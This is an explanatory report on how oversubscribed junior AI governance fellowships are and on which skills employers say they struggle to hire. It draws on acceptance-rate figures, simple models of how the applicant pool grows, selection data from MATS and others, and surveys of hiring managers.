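# Competition for junior AI governance posts and the shortage of technically skilled policy staff

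## AI governance jobs and the people who apply for them

AI governance is the work of studying and making the laws, standards, institutions and company rules that shape how people build and use AI. It is a young occupation. GovAI, a research institute with its main office in London, began at Yale University in 2016 as one of the first academic groups to study what progress in AI would mean for policy, according to its *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*. Ten years later, think tanks, research institutes, legislatures, government agencies and AI companies employ people to do this work, and the European Union, California and New York have placed legal requirements on the companies that develop the most advanced systems.

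Junior AI governance posts, especially the short paid ones known as fellowships, attract far more applicants than they can take, yet employers report that they cannot find enough people who understand both AI systems and policymaking. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports that applications to the institute's three-month fellowship rose steeply again. In the same report, its director, Ben Garfinkel, called expertise and staffing inside key institutions, especially government bodies, "uncomfortably scarce". In July 2026 the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places specialists in US government offices, opened a rapid-response programme for similar reasons. Ogar (2026) reported in *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* that policymakers kept running into a shortage of government staff who know AI and cybersecurity. GovAI and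 Horizon both train or place such people, which gives them some reason to see a shortage, though they may still be right that one exists.

### What the work consists of

*How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination* divides the field into six kinds of work: government, policy research, industry, advocacy and lobbying, third-party auditing, and international coordination. Daily tasks vary considerably by employer.

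Think tanks try to influence decisions that other people make. A common task is to read a draft bill and tell the legislator's office what would go wrong with it. Fellows at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, review legislative drafts, write briefings and work on technical guidelines, according to IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*. Much of this work takes a long time to have any effect, or never has one. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, began research on AI export controls in 2019, when few policymakers were thinking about the technology. Its researchers were ready to testify to Congress when the government later needed their expertise, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research*.

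Research institutes take on questions that need months of analysis. One GovAI researcher spent part of 2025 estimating the cost of building and running a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre in the United States and in the United Arab Emirates. The totals were similar, which suggested that American companies were interested in the Gulf for some reason other than lower costs. Research institutes and think tanks overlap (GovAI also calls itself a think tank), and people move easily between them.

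Legislative staff typically write memos of a page or two that summarise an issue and recommend a position. They then help to plan the hearing at which a committee questions witnesses about the issue. Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*, an earlier programme that placed people in legislative offices, warned applicants for congressional placements to expect a fairly broad portfolio. Portfolios are still broad. According to TechCongress (2026), a nonprofit that places technologists in Congress, one technologist who joined a House member's permanent staff in 2025 covers labour and trade, manufacturing, consumer protection and telecommunications as well as emerging technologies.

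Agencies carry out what legislatures and presidents decide. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Department of Commerce, specifies which AI chips need an export licence and where they may be sent, so an official there may spend a week on the wording of one product category. Agency staff also do a lot of coordination. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) listed editing policy documents, dealing with other agencies and briefing senior colleagues among the duties of people it placed in the executive branch.

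Much governance work at AI companies concerns safety frameworks. These documents set thresholds beyond which a system would pose unacceptable risk and describe the measures meant to keep the company's systems below them. GovAI advises companies on these frameworks and expected much of that work in 2026 to concern compliance with the Californian, New York and European rules. For a company employee, compliance might mean taking one clause of a new law and writing down who must test what, and when, before a model goes on sale.

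### The fellowship as a way in

A fellowship is a paid, fixed-term post that people use as a way into the field. It often consists of about three months of mentored work, but some fellowships are placements of a year or more. (GovAI also gives the title "Research Fellow" to longer-term employees, who hold ordinary jobs.)

Fellowships became a common way into AI governance partly because the other routes are poor. According to *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, US agencies hire slowly and opaquely, set strict formatting rules for applications, and take months to reply, but a fellowship lets a candidate avoid many of these hurdles. Entry-level policy jobs seldom concern AI, and a congressional intern can expect to spend much of the day answering phones. 80,000 Hours still recommends such jobs for the contacts and the knowledge of how Washington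 works, but a graduate who wants to work on AI this year will look at fellowships first.

Fellowships also suit employers. A think tank sees three months of someone's work before deciding whether to make a permanent offer, and IAPS has hired some of its own fellows. A government office that hosts a Horizon fellow gets a full-time worker whose salary Horizon pays.

The programmes' own figures suggest that many fellows go on to work in policy. About 60% of GovAI's alumni have a longer-term role in AI governance a year after their fellowship. Horizon says that more than 90% of its alumni moved into full-time policy or government roles, in an announcement published as Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Of more than 130 people whom TechCongress has placed, 35 became permanent congressional staff. These figures cannot be used to rank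 the programmes, because each organisation counts something different. TechCongress's figure, for example, leaves out everyone who went to an agency or a think tank. The figures also do not show how many of these people, whom the programmes picked for their promise, would have entered the field without a fellowship.

Research posts and placements in government offices are both called fellowships, but they are quite different jobs. An IAPS fellow spends two weeks in Washington learning the policy landscape, then ten weeks working with a mentor. Fellows on the research track agree on a question with a supervisor, do the analysis, and aim to produce something publishable. GovAI's fellows choose their own research project and attend seminars alongside it. Research fellows leave with work they can show their next employer.

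Horizon's 2027 fellows train part-time and remotely from January to March, practising memo writing and learning how the federal government works. In April and May they approach possible host offices, while Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews. Full-time work usually starts in the summer and lasts six months for junior fellows and twelve for the rest, with a possible second term. The host directs all of the fellow's work. According to an interview with Horizon in the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I*, a fellow may also spend one year at a think tank and the next in Congress or the executive branch. Fellows leave mostly with contacts, references and a knowledge of procedure, since memos to a senator rarely carry the drafter's name.

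Differences in eligibility also affect how many people apply. IAPS requires neither technical expertise nor policy experience, and it takes remote fellows from many countries. GovAI can sponsor short visas for its London fellowship. Most federal roles require US citizenship, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*. Horizon's junior fellows, who typically have under three years of full-time work and no doctorate, can go only to think tanks. So a recent graduate cannot use Horizon to enter a government office straight away, while a three-month research post is open to much of the world. The research post would probably draw more applicants even if both kinds of programme were equally attractive.

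### Three kinds of worker, and one ambiguous word

A policy generalist is someone trained in policy, law, social science or the humanities who has no specialist technical skill in AI, computing hardware or security. Clara, an invented example, is 25 and has a master's degree in international relations. She wrote her dissertation on the EU's AI Act and interned with a member of parliament. She writes quickly and well and can explain what a safety framework is for, but she cannot judge whether a company's test results support its conclusions.

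Technical policy staff use working knowledge of machine learning, hardware or security to write, assess or carry out policy. Anil, a fictional example, spent five years building software for large clusters of AI chips. He now works for an export-control agency, where he reads draft rules and points out which chips they would fail to cover.

Operations staff run organisations, programmes, finance or hiring. Ruth, the last of these fictional examples, managed grants and payroll at a medical charity for ten years. A think tank then hired her because it had grown from eight employees to forty and nobody knew who was supposed to approve contracts.

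People do move between these categories. Retooling means gaining new skills, credentials or published work to qualify for a different kind of post. Clara would be retooling if she spent a year on machine-learning courses in the hope of getting a job like Anil's.

Writers on AI governance use "generalist" for both junior applicants like Clara and experienced staff like Ruth. Complaints that the field has too many generalists are about junior applicants with policy, law or humanities degrees. Reports of a generalist shortage, including a 2026 review of talent constraints and a 2026 inquiry into operations hiring, usually concern experienced people who can run a programme, a recruitment round or a whole organisation. Both claims can be true because they are about different people, and Clara would be making a serious mistake if she read the reported shortage as good news for herself.

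GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* (2026), which advertises a fellowship for people who do not want to do research, lists operations and communications staff, research and programme managers, and policy engagement professionals as some of the people most in demand. It sets no formal requirements, but GovAI expects the most promising candidates to have relevant professional experience already. Policy engagement means dealing with officials and legislators. Plenty of people who do it well must have started out much like Clara, but they have since built a record of doing it, which a 25-year-old cannot get from a course.

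### Oversubscription and shortage

A programme is oversubscribed when it has many more applications than places, whether or not the applicants are qualified. This is measured by the programme's acceptance rate, which is the number of places awarded divided by the number of applications received in the same round.

A programme's acceptance rate understates applicants' chances of finding a place somewhere, because people apply to several programmes. Suppose that 1,000 people each apply to the same five programmes, and that each programme has 20 places. Each programme accepts 2% of its applicants, but if nobody takes two places, 10% of the applicants get in somewhere. In general, if each person sends *k* applications and takes at most one place, the average acceptance rate understates the share of people who find a place by a factor of *k*. These figures don't show how many of the 900 people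 left without a place could have done the work. To estimate that, one would need to know how many of them met the programmes' own standards. The number of places can also depend on the quality of the applicants, as it does at IAPS, which sets only an upper limit on the size of its cohort.

A shortage exists when, at the pay and conditions employers offer, posts stay open or go to people below the standard sought. An employer's statement that good people are hard to find is weak evidence of this, since nearly every employer believes it. Better evidence would be a post that stayed empty after two advertisements, a search that ended with a less qualified appointment than planned, or several candidates in a row who turned the job down. The reason for a vacancy also matters. Many federal roles require a security clearance, which for White House posts can take from some months to more than a year,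 and a vacancy during that wait does not show a lack of people able to do the job.

Pay may also reflect the shortage. Horizon's regular 2027 fellowship offers $130,000 to people with three or more years of relevant experience. For its rapid-response programme, advertised the same summer to people with roughly two to six years or more, the pay range starts at $170,000. The difference of at least $40,000 is consistent with a scarcity of people who can be useful to a federal office from the first day, but Horizon may also have offered more because it wanted these fellows in place as soon as possible. The higher pay is not for technical skill alone, since Ogar lists national security policy and US-China policy among the kinds of expertise that qualify.

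The field, and even a single organisation, can therefore have too many applicants for some jobs and too few qualified applicants for others. A thousand applications from people like Clara will not fill a vacancy for someone like Anil unless some of those applicants already have his skills or can learn them reasonably quickly. Evidence on whether this is happening comes from programme records, employers' accounts of their hiring, job advertisements, government recruitment drives and the later careers of people who retrained.

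## How many people apply, and for how many places

GovAI received 18,000 applications for its three-month fellowship in 2025, up from 9,700 in 2024. It hosted 74 fellows that year according to its director, or 81 according to the main text of its annual report. Either way, fewer than one in 200 applications led to a place.

Smaller programmes are oversubscribed too. Globethics, whose fellows spend a week at AI summits in Geneva, had more than 1,660 applications for 14 places in 2026, according to Globethics' *Ethical AI Governance Fellowship*. Pivotal, which runs a nine-week research fellowship in London on AI safety and policy, typically accepts about 3%. ERA, a similar fellowship in Cambridge, took 31 people from 631 applications in an early summer round that also covered climate, biosecurity and nuclear risk. The most detailed records come from MATS, a fellowship mainly for technical research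 on AI safety, which also has tracks for policy and for technical governance. In summer 2026 it had 2,203 applicants, according to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*

| Programme | Year | Applications | Places | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | 2024 | 9,700 | about 36 | 0.4% |
| GovAI | 2025 | 18,000 | 74 or 81 | 0.4–0.5% |
| Globethics | 2026 | over 1,660 | 14 | 0.8% |
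| Pivotal | third quarter of 2026 | not stated | about 25 | typically about 3% |
| MATS, policy and strategy | summer 2026 | 445 | 17 | 3.8% |
| MATS, technical governance | summer 2026 | 373 | 20 | 5.4% |
| MATS, all tracks | summer 2026 | 2,203 | 126 | 5.7% |
| ERA, all subjects | early summer round | 631 | 31 | 4.9% |

Part of the spread in these rates comes from differences in counting. GovAI's figures cover whole years, with two rounds in 2024 and three in 2025, and some fellows who started in January presumably applied the year before. MATS removed duplicate applications and counted offers as places. Its applicants could also choose several tracks, so the same person can appear in more than one row, and someone who chose the policy track may have received an offer from a technical mentor.

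The length of the form probably also affects how many people apply. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, an applicant writing as yeedrag (2025), who tried several fellowships in one season, logged 22 hours on MATS alone, 13 of them on questions for particular mentors. A form like that puts off people who are only mildly interested. Globethics takes a week in Geneva, which people can do without leaving a job, so it would probably attract many casual applicants even if AI governance were a much less popular career.

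Very low acceptance rates also occur outside AI governance. Tech Policy Press, which funds reporting and analysis on technology and democracy, chose ten fellows from more than 2,200 applications for 2026 (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *Tech Policy Press Announces 2026 Fellows*). Its acceptance rate was under 0.5%, about the same as GovAI's.

Several well-known programmes publish how many places they offer but not how many people applied. IAPS's *2025 AI Policy Fellows* lists 27 people, and IAPS plans to take up to 45 in spring 2027. The Talos Network, which trains people for AI policy jobs in Europe, takes about 50 a year, according to its *Support Talos AI Policy Placements*. A 2026 review of talent constraints in AI safety lists 15 to 20 policy and governance fellowships and gives a rough guess of a few hundred people finishing them each year. If that is roughly right, GovAI alone receives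 many times more applications than there are places in the whole field.

### Applications and people

Nobody has published a count of how many people submitted these applications, but there must be considerably fewer people than applications. Even within the one ERA round, 631 applications came from 556 people, because some applied in more than one subject.

Applying to a second fellowship also takes much less work than applying to the first. yeedrag advises putting real effort into the general MATS form because most fellowships ask similar questions, so applicants can reuse their polished answers with few changes. When people apply to several fellowships, different programmes spend time reviewing the same candidates, which is partly why *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* proposes that fellowships write letters of recommendation for promising ones.

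Many applicants also come back. About 26% of the summer 2026 applicants had applied to MATS before, according to MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*

These repeat applications lower the acceptance rate. In the earlier invented example, 1,000 people applied to five programmes with 100 places in all. Suppose now that another 1,000 people apply for the first time each year, that 60% of those rejected apply again the next year, and that still nobody takes more than one place.

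In the first year 2% of applications succeed, as before. Of the 900 people rejected, 540 return. In the second year there are therefore 1,540 applicants and 7,700 applications, and the success rate drops to 1.3%. In the third year it is about 1.1%. The pool stops growing when the number of people leaving equals the number arriving. If *P* is the size of the pool at that point, then

*P* = 1,000 + 0.6 × (*P* − 100)

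which gives *P* = 2,350. Those 2,350 people send 11,750 applications a year for 100 places, so 0.85% of applications succeed. Yet there is still one place for every ten newcomers, and 10% of newcomers do eventually get one. The acceptance rate has fallen by more than half although the number of newcomers and the number of places have not changed at all.

The 60% return rate is a guess and may be too high. Returning applicants make up 57% of the pool in the example but only 26% in MATS's records. The example would match MATS's share if about 28% of rejected people returned. The pool would then settle at about 1,350 people, and 1.5% of applications would succeed. The true return rate is probably higher than 28%, because MATS counts people as first-time applicants even if other fellowships have rejected them, and because a growing field always has a large share of newcomers.

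The example also overstates newcomers' chances because it assumes that all applicants are equally likely to get in and that nobody takes more than one place. At MATS, mentors listed 15.2% of returning applicants as people they would take, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. Returning applicants may have improved, or the weaker ones may have given up. At least six of the 27 IAPS fellows of 2025 had already held another AI fellowship or were in the middle of one, at GovAI, Pivotal, MATS or elsewhere. If a fifth of the 100 places in the example went to people who had already held one, only 8% of newcomers would ever get in.

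### Whether competition has worsened

Pivotal's organisers guess that acceptance rates across AI safety programmes stayed roughly constant over two years, although applicants tend to believe that fellowships get harder to enter every year. The organisers think the programmes grew along with the interest in them. Pivotal itself went from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025.

GovAI's figures fit this view. It had 81 fellows in 2025, 125% more than the year before, which implies 36 in 2024. Applications almost doubled, but places grew slightly faster, so the acceptance rate rose from about 0.37% in 2024 to between 0.41% and 0.45% in 2025. Some of the growth in applications came from an extra round in 2025. Applications per round rose by roughly a quarter, from about 4,850 to 6,000.

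MATS has a longer history, and most of the fall in its acceptance rate happened early. Its organisers report that it accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, when it first took open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025. The reported rate for summer 2026 was slightly higher, at 5.7%, though MATS may have treated duplicate and unfinished applications differently from the year before.

Evidence from two programmes supports Pivotal's guess for the recent past. Acceptance rates were already very low by 2024 and have not clearly fallen since. Even at a constant rate, more applications mean more rejections, and GovAI turned down about 9,700 applications in 2024 and about 17,900 in 2025. Keeping the rate steady also depends on programmes continuing to expand. GovAI planned for around 100 fellows in 2026, nearly a quarter more than in 2025, so its acceptance rate will fall if applications grow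 by much more than that.

Even if the acceptance rate stays the same, a person of fixed ability will also find it harder to get in if the other applicants get better. There is only indirect evidence on this. In MATS's analysis of its own selection (MATS, 2026), mentors gave their fellows average ratings of 7.2 to 7.5 out of 10 in each of four successive cohorts. The standard of those admitted therefore seems to have been fairly steady, unless mentors came to expect more and rated more strictly.

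### Pivotal's calculator

Pivotal worries that low acceptance rates scare off people who ought to apply, and it offers them a simple calculator. The calculator treats an application as a bet. The applicant stakes a few hours of work against a small chance of a large gain, and the expected gain is roughly

*p* × (*F* + *I* − *C*) + £10 − *h* × *t*

Here *p* is the chance of getting in, *F* is the stipend and *C* is what the applicant would otherwise earn over the same weeks. *I* is the money value the applicant puts on everything else about the fellowship, such as contacts and the chance to do useful work. The form takes *h* hours, and the applicant values an hour at *t*. The £10 is a small allowance for what a person learns by applying.

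Pivotal gives the example of an undergraduate who thinks her chance of getting a place is only 2%. The stipend is £7,500, she values the other benefits at £8,000, and she would otherwise earn £3,000 from part-time work, so a place is worth a net £12,500 to her. A 2% chance of that is worth £250. Applying takes four hours, which she values at £20 each, so she comes out about £170 ahead. With these numbers, she should apply unless her chance is below about 0.6%, which is higher than GovAI's acceptance rate but lower than that of Globethics.

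A young professional who would give up a £16,000 salary loses £20 on average by applying, even with a 10% chance of success and £10,000 of other benefits, if the form takes him three hours and his time is worth £60 an hour. If he finishes it in two hours, he gains £40 on average. Both results depend on the £10,000 figure, which is largely a guess.

One applicant objected to the calculator, arguing that the average acceptance rate is a poor guide because chances are probably very unequal, with a few people likely to get in and most having almost no chance. The applicant added that active job-seekers who skip one application spend the time on another, perhaps one with better odds and more chance of an interview, and that repeated rejection is demoralising. Pivotal's organisers replied that people who hate applying can assign a higher value to their time. This works arithmetically but does not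 address the first objection, because someone with almost no chance may not know it.

The calculator also leaves out how each extra application slightly lowers everyone else's chance. Together, the applications also take a lot of time. ERA asked people to spend no more than two hours on its form, but the 17 successful applicants who answered a survey had spent 6.8 hours on average, and one had spent 20. If all 631 applications took the average time, applicants spent about 4,300 hours in total, or nearly 140 hours for each of the 31 places. ERA called its two-hour request unrealistic and decided to shorten the form slightly. Pivotal has cut its main form to under an hour for most people, plus 15 to 30 minutes for each mentor. A shorter form saves everyone time, but it will probably attract more applications and so lower the acceptance rate further.

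### A selection round from form to offer

MATS expected about 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026, according to its *Summer 2026*. Applicants first described their background and motivation and chose the tracks that interested them. A language model then screened out the roughly one in ten who clearly fell short of a minimum standard.

The next stage was much harsher, and MATS rejected about 60% of those who had passed the screen. It again used a language model, this time to score applications. The criteria for the governance tracks were research skills, analytical communication and soft skills, with an adjustment for how relevant the applicant's experience was.

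The remaining 804 people applied to particular mentors or research teams. These mentors invited 519 of them to a test or an interview, and ranked the ones they were willing to take. MATS made offers to 126 of the 189 people ranked and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

| Stage | All applicants | Policy and strategy | Technical governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 445 | 373 |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 (90.4%) | 402 (90.3%) | 341 (91.4%) |
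| Reached the mentors | 804 (36.5%) | 201 (45.2%) | 157 (42.1%) |
| Ranked by a mentor | 189 (8.6%) | 30 (6.7%) | 25 (6.7%) |
| Received an offer | 126 (5.7%) | 17 (3.8%) | 20 (5.4%) |

Applicants interested in policy did better than average until they reached the mentors and worse afterwards. Mentors ranked 15% of the policy and strategy applicants who got that far, compared with 24% of all applicants. The policy mentors may have had fewer places to fill or been harder to please, or the scoring stage may have let through more weak policy applicants than weak technical ones.

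Other programmes use much the same steps in a different order. ERA interviewed 80 people in an early round and accepted 31 of them. It now invites roughly the top 20% of applicants to a first interview, then holds a shorter second interview and contacts referees, according to ERA's *About the Fellowship*. IAPS sets a written task and a short recorded interview before a live one, and makes its final choices about two months after its first replies. Pivotal adds a task set by the mentor. Most rejected applicants are therefore judged on their application form and never speak to anyone.

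### How well selection predicts performance

MATS compared applications from earlier rounds with the ratings that mentors later gave the fellows. In three cohorts, everything in the application together explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. The rest came from factors outside the application, such as how well a fellow and a mentor got on, and from inconsistent rating. Mentors scored fellows on four qualities, but the four scores tended to rise and fall together, as they would if each mentor had based them all on one overall impression.

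The coding test did worst. In three cohorts, a good score made admission considerably more likely but had practically no relationship to the mentor's later rating. MATS's analysis recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. The evidence against the test is slightly weaker than it seems, because only people who were admitted have ratings. Most of them had done well on the test, and it is hard to detect the effect of a skill among people who nearly all have it. The test might still help identify applicants who cannot program at all. To find out, MATS would have to admit some people with poor scores and see how they did.

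There are no performance ratings yet for the governance tracks in the summer 2026 round, only evidence on whether the scores agreed with the mentors' choices. MATS's *B5 — Does the policy/governance rubric work?* measures how often a randomly chosen applicant whom a mentor ranked scored higher than a randomly chosen applicant whom no mentor ranked. This happened 71% of the time with the policy and strategy score and 75% with the technical governance score, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

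These percentages somewhat overstate how well the scores predicted mentors' choices, because applicants with low scores usually did not reach a mentor and so could not be chosen. On the technical side, the same statistic dropped from 82% for the whole pool to 68% among people whom mentors considered. The figure for a writing test, which one might expect to suit policy work particularly well, was 53%, but only 82 people took it, so the true figure could be anywhere from 38% to 69%.

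ERA found that its interviews considerably changed how its candidates ranked. The application form and the interview were evidently measuring different things, or measuring the same thing badly. ERA combined them in a 5:3 weighting, with more weight on the form, but did not report which better predicted good research.

The evidence is consistent with scores being useful for identifying the weakest applicants but too imprecise to sort the good ones well. Mentors at MATS ranked none of the 91 governance applicants with low marks for research skills. Near the cut-off, however, an applicant who gets a place may be no better than several who don't, and another programme might easily choose differently. Good candidates therefore have a reason to apply widely and try again, which adds to the number of applications.

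### Unfilled places and suitable applicants

The 2026 review of talent constraints found that most governance fellowships had plenty of applications, but at least a few accepted fewer people than they had room for. The review suggests that these programmes may have struggled to find applicants who met their basic requirements. It gives no names or numbers, and the research behind the finding was unpublished when the review appeared.

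In *Announcing Our 2025 Fellows*, TechCongress called recruitment for its 2025 group its most competitive yet. It placed 14 people. It hoped to recruit 20 for 2026 (*Fellowship Recruitment and Selections*, 2025). It also took applications on a rolling basis for a limited period without advertising them widely (*Apply to Our Fellowship Programs*). In January 2026 it placed 15 (Khan, *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections*, 2026), fewer than it had hoped, even though it had opened the 2026 round to specialists in climate, space, criminal justice and digital service delivery.

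TechCongress wants people with hands-on experience of technology or a related field. For its senior posts, which pay a stipend of $96,720 a year, it also wants at least eight years of work or postgraduate study. Many applications from recent politics graduates would therefore not help it much. A shortage of suitable applicants could explain the gap, but candidates may instead have turned down offers, or money for the last five places may not have arrived.

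Places can also stay empty because fellows and mentors have to match. Pivotal tells applicants that a strong match with a particular mentor can matter more than their overall background, and at IAPS, mentors make the final decision on whether to work with a fellow. A mentor who studies how to verify limits on AI chips may find nobody suitable among hundreds of people who want to write about regulation. The IAPS Washington track is also open only to people who already have the right to work in the United States. Because selection is so imprecise, some programmes have probably left places empty while rejecting people who could have filled them.

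ERA planned for about 20 fellows but took 31 because it liked the applications so much. It could not host them all, so it let some work remotely.

MATS's figures allow a rough estimate of how many suitable people miss out. In the policy and strategy track, mentors ranked 30 people and 17 received offers, which leaves 13 whom a mentor was willing to take. That is 13 of the 428 people without an offer, far fewer than the 3.8% acceptance rate would suggest. Thirteen is a minimum, because a mentor with one place to fill has little reason to rank a tenth candidate. The true number for that track probably lies between 13 and 184, a generous upper figure that counts everyone who reached the mentors but received no offer.

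Application counts include people who were rejected for different reasons. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026), which analyses rejection letters from more than 20 organisations, divides rejected applicants into near misses, people who need more training, people who applied to the wrong track and long shots. Some organisers clearly consider the near misses suitable. Horizon's career accelerator, for example, invites its best unsuccessful applicants to an expenses-paid workshop in Washington and adds them to lists of promising candidates.

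The counts show even less about what applicants have studied or done. In ERA's early round, AI governance attracted 167 applications and technical AI research 127, but those numbers show only what people wanted to work on. MATS found that most of its governance applicants had experience at least somewhat relevant to policy or technical work, but did not publish how many had each kind. Lists of fellows give more detail, but only about the people who got in. The 2025 IAPS group included a Georgetown student, a former White House official and a Microsoft product manager with a doctorate, so a recent graduate like Clara was competing with people at very different stages of their careers. It is still unknown how many of the thousands who failed to get into such programmes resemble Clara, and how many are engineers like Anil who have never written a policy memo.

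## What employers say they cannot find

Since 2023, researchers and career organisations have several times asked people who hire for AI governance and AI safety which workers they struggle to find. The answers include people with government experience, people who can run an organisation, and technical researchers with a sense of strategy. No employer in these studies reported a shortage of recent policy graduates, although some of the requirements are loose enough that a few graduates might meet them.

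### People who can turn strategy into policy

The fullest and oldest public account of governance hiring dates from 2023, when a researcher interviewed a small number of people who hired for research institutes, think tanks and AI companies about the kinds of people they wanted. Two others described the needs in technical work.

All the teams wanted people to do policy development, which means deciding what a government or company should do about AI and describing it in enough detail for that organisation to act on it. Demand was high because opportunities to influence policy had become more frequent. Few people could do the work because it requires someone who can judge whether a policy would do more good than harm and who also knows who would have to carry it out, and how. For example, someone might argue convincingly that governments should license the most powerful AI systems without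 knowing which department could issue the licences.

Technical researchers were scarce too, especially for questions that nobody had yet defined well. A think tank can pay a contractor to answer a precise question about a chip, but it can't easily outsource one like "how good will decentralised AI training get?", an example from the interviews. Decentralised training spreads the work of building an AI system across computers in many places. Before anyone can research the question, somebody has to decide what "good" means and why a policymaker would care, which takes strategic judgement as well as technical expertise.

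Some interviewees also described common weaknesses in junior researchers. Many knew too little about how institutions make decisions, how companies train advanced AI systems, or how governments had dealt with earlier problems such as cybersecurity. Some put too much effort into learning who was working on what in AI governance, which is easy to pick up later. Poor writing held others back.

These interviews are weak evidence of a shortage, because the employers described people they would like to hire and may not have had a post open. GovAI also had a large influence on the findings. It was one of only two research institutes they name, and its director advised on the project. One reader pointed out that the needs may differ by country, since someone could be highly qualified for this work in Britain and badly underqualified for it in the United States.

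### Experience of government

The 2026 review of talent constraints still treated those interviews as the most comprehensive public source on governance hiring. Its author had collected every relevant post and document from about three years and found almost no public information on what governance organisations currently needed. Some newer data pointed to a strong need for people who combine technical understanding with policy knowledge, and for experienced political operators, who know how to get a proposal through a legislature or an agency, but the data were unpublished, so outsiders cannot check how many employers were involved or what they were asked to fill. The author was less certain about governance than about any other part of the field.

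More recent interviews mostly cover AI safety as a whole, with governance as a small part. In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about hiring constraints and gaps in candidates' skills. In governance, candidates mainly lacked solid policy knowledge combined with direct government experience. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch, or what regulators can do.

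This is almost the reverse of the complaint that policy organisations lack technical people. Anil, the engineer in the earlier example, would have been one of these candidates before his agency job taught him how officials write a rule. The interviewees thought that much of what these candidates lack, such as knowing when to raise an idea or how to work with people from both parties, cannot be learned from reading. They recommended placing candidates in congressional offices, agencies or think tanks, which they considered far more useful than policy projects done in isolation. If they are right, people who complete a research fellowship that ends in a paper will often still lack the experience employers most want, however hard the fellowship was to get into.

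*What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports a survey in which 38 leaders of AI safety organisations told 80,000 Hours about their hiring plans, the qualities they found hardest to obtain, and how applicants could prepare. The leaders said they struggled to hire good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI. Barnes does not say how many leaders named each group or how many ran governance organisations.

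Barnes concluded that one to three years of policy experience is plenty, and that people can get it by reading widely, building relationships, contributing to public consultations or doing legal work. Clara, the recent graduate, could come close to this within a year or two. She is much further from the typical policy lead described in *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, which BlueDot Impact, a provider of AI safety courses, based on conversations with more than ten hiring managers in research, policy and communications. That person has worked directly with government, has a strong network there, and has a record of turning complex technical research into clear memos. The two accounts may concern different posts, since Barnes was advising people on how to enter the field, while BlueDot's profile describes someone who can lead work from the start.

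### People who can run organisations

Several recent accounts find that the greatest shortage is outside research. *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists*, by Topaz, agucova and Bates (April 2026), describes a lack of programme managers, chiefs of staff, founders and similar staff. These "generalists" are closer to Ruth, the operations manager, than to Clara.

Topaz and colleagues drew on about 30 conversations with senior leaders over six months and on their own hiring. Research posts, including those at policy nonprofits and think tanks, attracted dozens of qualified applicants. Other posts often drew hundreds of applications but only zero to five people who met the core requirements of commitment to the mission, substantial knowledge of AI safety, and general competence. The organisations are anonymous, and the figures come partly from anecdotes. Still, the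 contrast makes a general shortage of governance researchers seem unlikely. Topaz and colleagues believe that the field now has more good policy ideas than it has capacity to get governments and companies to adopt them.

80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* cites two surveys, one by 80,000 Hours and one by a grantmaker, in which organisations struggled most to fill senior management and operations posts. One expert found programme managers much harder to recruit than researchers because fewer candidates wanted the job. More prestige or pay might solve this problem, since it is a lack of interest rather than ability.

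GovAI's list of the people most in demand comes from an advertisement for its applied fellowship, without supporting figures. The fellowship's projects do show what some of the work involves. Past fellows have managed policy engagement projects, designed training for policymakers and written memos on live policy questions. GovAI reports that the organisations proposing projects in summer 2026 included the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. These organisations evidently had work they wanted done, but an employer can welcome a three-month fellow without having the money for a permanent post.

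The 2026 inquiry into operations hiring had more mixed findings. It approached about 20 organisations and published findings from one written reply and seven interviews, including a follow-up with one participant. Most participants worked in governance or in recruiting and training people for AI safety. The questions covered how organisations find and judge candidates, which posts are hardest to fill, and whether the whole field has a shortage.

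Several participants had advertised posts and received few suitable applications. However, the leader of one small research organisation no longer considered operations hiring a serious problem, because a personal recommendation had led to the right person. Participants more often agreed that the field lacked people with years of experience in business, government or communications. Several thought a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks, while their professional judgement would take years to develop. One reader of the findings thought weeks would be enough only with a great deal of individual mentoring.

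### Technical skill, seniority or a combination

Employers could be short of technical skill, of senior people, or of people who have several skills at once. Each shortage would call for a different remedy. Clara could learn some machine learning in a year, but not gain ten years of management experience in that time. The main interviews and surveys support the three possibilities to different degrees.

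| Evidence | Technical skill | Seniority | Combination of skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 interviews | Scarce for loosely defined questions | Little direct evidence | Strategy with knowledge of how to carry out policy |
| Barnes, 38 leaders | Not among the hardest qualities to find | One to three years of policy experience is plenty | AI knowledge with policy experience, Mandarin or European citizenship |
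| MATS Research, 23 interviews | Many governance candidates already have it | Too few people who can supervise others | Policy knowledge with direct government experience |
| BlueDot Impact, more than ten managers | Policy leads need enough to explain research | People who can lead work without supervision | A strong record with serious concern about AI risk |
| Topaz and colleagues, about 30 conversations | Research posts attract dozens of qualified people | Capable junior people could learn the work | Competence with commitment and knowledge of the field |

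These studies offer the least evidence for a shortage of technical skill alone. The technical researchers employers wanted in 2023 also needed strategic judgement, and MATS's interviewees had met plenty of technically able people who did not understand government. However, the studies cover few government agencies, and agencies' own attempts to recruit technical staff may show a different shortage.

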